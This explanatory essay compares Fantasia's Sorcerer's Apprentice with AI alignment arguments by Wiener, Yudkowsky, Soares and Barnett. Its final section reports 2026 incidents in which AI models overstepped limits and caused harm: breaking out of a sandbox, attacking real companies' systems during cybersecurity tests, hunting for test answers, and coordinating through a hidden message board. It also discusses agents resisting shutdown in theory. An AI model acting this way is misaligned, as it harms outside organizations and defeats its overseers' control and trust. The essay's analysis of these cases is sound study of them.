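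The essay's Freudian reading is more elaborate than a cartoon of under ten minutes needs, and its "phallic automatons" will not persuade many skeptics, but it describes the tone of the ending better than Zipes does. Yen Sid is stern, but he punishes Mickey with a single swat, and Mickey goes back to the job he had at the start. Taylor doesn't quite preach obedience in his introduction either. He says the apprentice's mistake was using the tricks "before learning how to control them", which means he could still use them later.

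Luke Jaeger, an animator writing for Animation Studies, interprets Yen Sid, with his beard, beaked nose and Moses-like parting of the waters, as an antisemitic caricature of the studio heads and union organizers whom Disney resented. Commenters on the essay raised good objections. The animators gave the sorcerer Disney's own mannerisms, and the studio finished the segment in 1938, two years before the union leader Jaeger names had joined the Screen Cartoonists Guild. Jaeger is more convincing about the brooms. He describes the spell as "workplace automation", and the army that rises from the splinters as an industrialist's nightmare about his own workforce.

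Zipes and the psychiatric essay both end their accounts with the swat, but moments later in *Fantasia* Mickey shakes Stokowski's hand, so his humiliation seems brief.

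## How have talks on AI risk used the film, and does the comparison hold?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained it with stills from the Mickey segment in a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and Nate Soares did the same in a talk at Google published in 2017. Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make future AI systems safe, and Soares was its executive director.

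The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the tale as a warning about machines long before these talks. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine can work faster than people can follow, so they may learn too late that they should have switched it off. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold.

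In Wiener's short retelling, a boy makes the broom carry water and is close to drowning when his master returns. Wiener adds that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's spell books for a charm to stop the broom. That search is in the film but not in Goethe's ballad, so Wiener may have been remembering the film, though spell books are common in stories about magicians.

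Wiener returned to the tale in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where his main concern was that machines take their goals literally. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side dies out, unless its programmed definition of victory includes survival. He wrote that "a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to.

### The broom as a computer program

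Yudkowsky and Soares expressed much the same worry in terms of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, which an agent tries to maximize. In the transcript published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky explains why he expects advanced AI systems to behave as if they had one. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose could spend a fortune on taxis going in circles. An agent that never wastes resources this way acts as if it scored outcomes consistently.

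Soares introduces the film as an alternative to *The Terminator*, whose killer robot often illustrates articles about AI. He had once mocked this habit to a journalist, whose article ran the quote next to a Terminator picture. He told Nautilus that Mickey's broom does its task "all too well", without rebelling or developing a will of its own.

In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of the Google talk, Soares imagines that Mickey has written a program for the broom. The broom's score, $U_{\text{broom}}$, is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the expected (average) score $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{broom}} \mid a]$ for each action $a$ open to the broom, then picks an action with a high expected score.

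Everything goes well until the next still, where the cauldron overflows. Soares gives two reasons. The first is that Mickey cares about many things he left out of the program.

| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | Not counted | −10 |
| It's funny | Not counted | +0.2 |
| Someone gets killed | Not counted | −1,000,000 |

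Soares adds that the real list would have "a whole lot more" on it. In Yudkowsky's version, a death counts for only 1,000 points, though he says the figure should probably be a bit higher. He points out that the missing rows would hardly matter if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, since Mickey and the broom both prefer it full. They matter when the broom has other options, such as pouring in more water.

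The second, less obvious reason is that the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom gets one point for a full cauldron and nothing extra for more buckets, but its program maximizes its *expected* score, which rises with the probability that the cauldron is full. If the broom is 99.9 percent sure and has time and buckets to spare, it will use them to become a little surer. The slides for a version of the talk, Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, express this as an inequality in which a 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected score than a 99.9 percent chance.

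An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems combine. Suppose one more bucket raises the chance of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9995. The broom's expected score rises by 0.0005, so it pours. Suppose the same bucket also raises the chance of a flood by 50 percentage points. If a flood counts as −10 for Mickey, his expected score falls by about 5, ten thousand times what the broom gains. The broom still pours because its program doesn't include floods.

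A small penalty per bucket would stop the broom from adding the extra one. If each bucket deducted 0.001 points, the extra bucket would lower the broom's expected score by 0.0005 overall. The broom would still fill the cauldron, since even twenty buckets would deduct only 0.02 points and a full cauldron is worth 1.

This fix works because buckets are the only danger in the example. Yudkowsky considers a more general fix, a penalty for every change the agent makes to the world apart from its task, and finds that it fails in strange ways. An agent that had to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might make sure the patient still died, to keep the death statistics the same. It might also trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

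### The axe as an off switch

Yudkowsky's next stills address the common objection that people can always pull the plug. They show Mickey attacking the broom with an axe, which Yudkowsky calls an "ad hoc off switch", and then the army of brooms. On his reading, the broom has built other agents so that the cauldron will get filled whatever happens to any one of them. It doesn't need a survival instinct or an instruction to multiply, because more brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely. Soares argues more generally that a system has a reason to prevent its own shutdown if it can predict that shutdown will lower its score.

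The obvious fix, writing the off switch into the broom's utility function, gives the broom a reason to influence whether Mickey presses the switch. Suppose the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron until someone presses the switch, and 1 for being suspended after that. If suspension is easier to achieve than a full cauldron, the broom will try to get Mickey to press the switch, and if suspension is harder, it will try to stop him.

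Yudkowsky's next attempt adds a correction, $\theta$, to the score for suspension so that both settings promise the same amount:

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid a]$$

For example, if the best plan for filling the cauldron has an expected utility of 0.999 and the best plan for suspension has one of 1, then $\theta$ is −0.001. The broom then gains nothing by influencing Mickey's decision. But the calculation also makes it act as though nobody will ever press the button, so it might disconnect the button as useless or build helpers that ignore it. Yudkowsky called the problem open in 2016, and Soares reported no solution in his talk either.

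The film fits the argument least well here. Mickey's broom shows no sign of expecting the axe, and the copies appear only because Mickey chops it up. An agent protecting its chances of success would have made its helpers earlier or hidden the axe. The stills are a useful warning that an improvised shutdown can make things much worse, but they don't show a machine resisting shutdown because it has worked out that it should.

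### Would a simpler broom do the same?

Soares calls the flood "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Yudkowsky concedes that arguing from a film is a fallacy, since events in fiction are not evidence, but he finds the flood plausible for an agent with this utility function.

Nothing in the film explains why the broom keeps going. It may be maximizing the chance of a full cauldron, but a plain command to carry water, with no instruction about when to stop, would explain the flood just as well. The second explanation is also closer to the original story, Goethe's ballad, in which the apprentice needs a particular word to end the spell and nothing suggests that the broom would stop by itself when the tubs were full.

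The difference matters because the two brooms would need different repairs. A programmer could fix the simple one with a single line telling it to stop when the water reaches the brim. A maximizing broom with the same line would keep checking whether the water had reached the brim, because it could always be slightly surer. It would probably also try other methods, such as looking for leaks or keeping Mickey out of the room. The simple explanation fits the film better, because the broom there only fetches and pours, and walks over Mickey when he gets in its way.

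Soares's contrast with *The Terminator* still holds, because neither kind of broom rebels. Wiener's point about literal-minded machines also holds. But the film doesn't support the argument from 99.9 percent certainty, which depends instead on the assumption that advanced AI systems will act like maximizers of expected scores.

### Does understanding the request solve the problem?

By 2023 people were using OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which, unlike Mickey's program, had no handwritten table of outcomes, yet usually took requests the way people meant them. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that alignment was easier than they had thought. He cited Soares's broom as an example of the failure they had expected.

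Barnett's argument concerned the missing rows in the table. MIRI had treated writing down a reliable score for outcomes as a hard problem, but people could now describe an outcome to a model and ask whether it was good or bad. The answers were nearly as good as an average person's, and Barnett expected them to improve. He predicted that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. He was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI could never understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

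Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, pointed out that a programmer could just as easily tell a machine to phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment.

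In May 2024 Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay that Barnett had quoted. In the essay, someone asks a wish-granting device to move their mother away from the center of a burning building, and the device blows the building up. Yudkowsky wrote in the note that the story is about how much a system would have to want in order to grant wishes safely, and was never about what an AI could understand.

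Both sides can quote the 2017 talk. Soares said that the serious question was how to ensure "that the objectives we've specified are correct", which supports Barnett's reading. But he also said that people would need systems that learn human values, because writing those values out by hand was hopeless. He used his table to explain the problem to an audience and wasn't proposing that anyone finish it.

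Barnett seems right that a modern Mickey wouldn't need to write most of the table. He could ask a language model to fill a cauldron without mentioning that he wants the workshop to stay dry. That deals with much of Soares's first difficulty, at least for everyday requests, but it does nothing about the second. It also doesn't guarantee that a system that can describe what Mickey wants will do it. Other commenters doubted that predicting and preferring were so clearly separate in GPT-4, which is useful largely because it turns predictions about what people want into answers. This was hard to settle while the models were mostly used for conversation, but by 2026 they were also carrying out long tasks on their own.

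### The brooms of 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published an essay called *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which opens with a stanza of Goethe. It argues that the poem, made popular by *Fantasia*, captures the current state of alignment. Its main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model was looking for the answers to its test. The essay reports that agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them.

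Like the broom, the model pursued the task it had been given and did harm along the way. But the broom does carry the water, while the model was trying to cheat, as if the broom had looked for a way to get the cauldron marked as full without going to the well. The essay also says that OpenAI's agents had been secretly working together through a hidden message board since early May. Mickey's brooms march in step, but nothing in the film suggests that they are conspiring.

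OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic published the first results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth incident in August. In each case, a Claude model was told in its test instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected, and it broke into real organizations' systems.

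Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, however, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

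That last finding is the closest match to Soares's broom, which causes a disaster without rebelling. The instructions were also incomplete, like Mickey's, because none specified which systems were off limits. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of that run with added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

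The models were also easier to stop than the broom. Anthropic replayed the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder it never stopped. Mickey's broom ignores him from the start, whereas this model obeyed at first but often carried on as before a few steps later. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

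The broom also does its damage after the cauldron is full, by adding water that nobody needs, whereas the Claude models did theirs while still trying to complete their exercises. They behaved like someone who will do almost anything to finish a job, which is worrying, but it is not the same as working endlessly to make more certain that a finished job is done. The incidents therefore support Soares's first difficulty, about harms that the goal leaves out, much more than his second, the argument from 99.9 percent certainty.

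*AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, also bears on Barnett's dispute with MIRI. Schneier and Raghavan count the sorcerer's apprentice among many old stories about wishes granted too literally. Their modern examples include an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. They conclude that AI still can't grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible.

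Anthropic's experiments suggest that this is only part of the problem. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, about 1 percent of the model's steps included a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it mostly didn't during the task, and clearer evidence often didn't change its actions. This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Bensinger were warning about than to a failure of understanding.

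Barnett's prediction about cauldrons still holds for most ordinary work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incident as severe as these four. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent.
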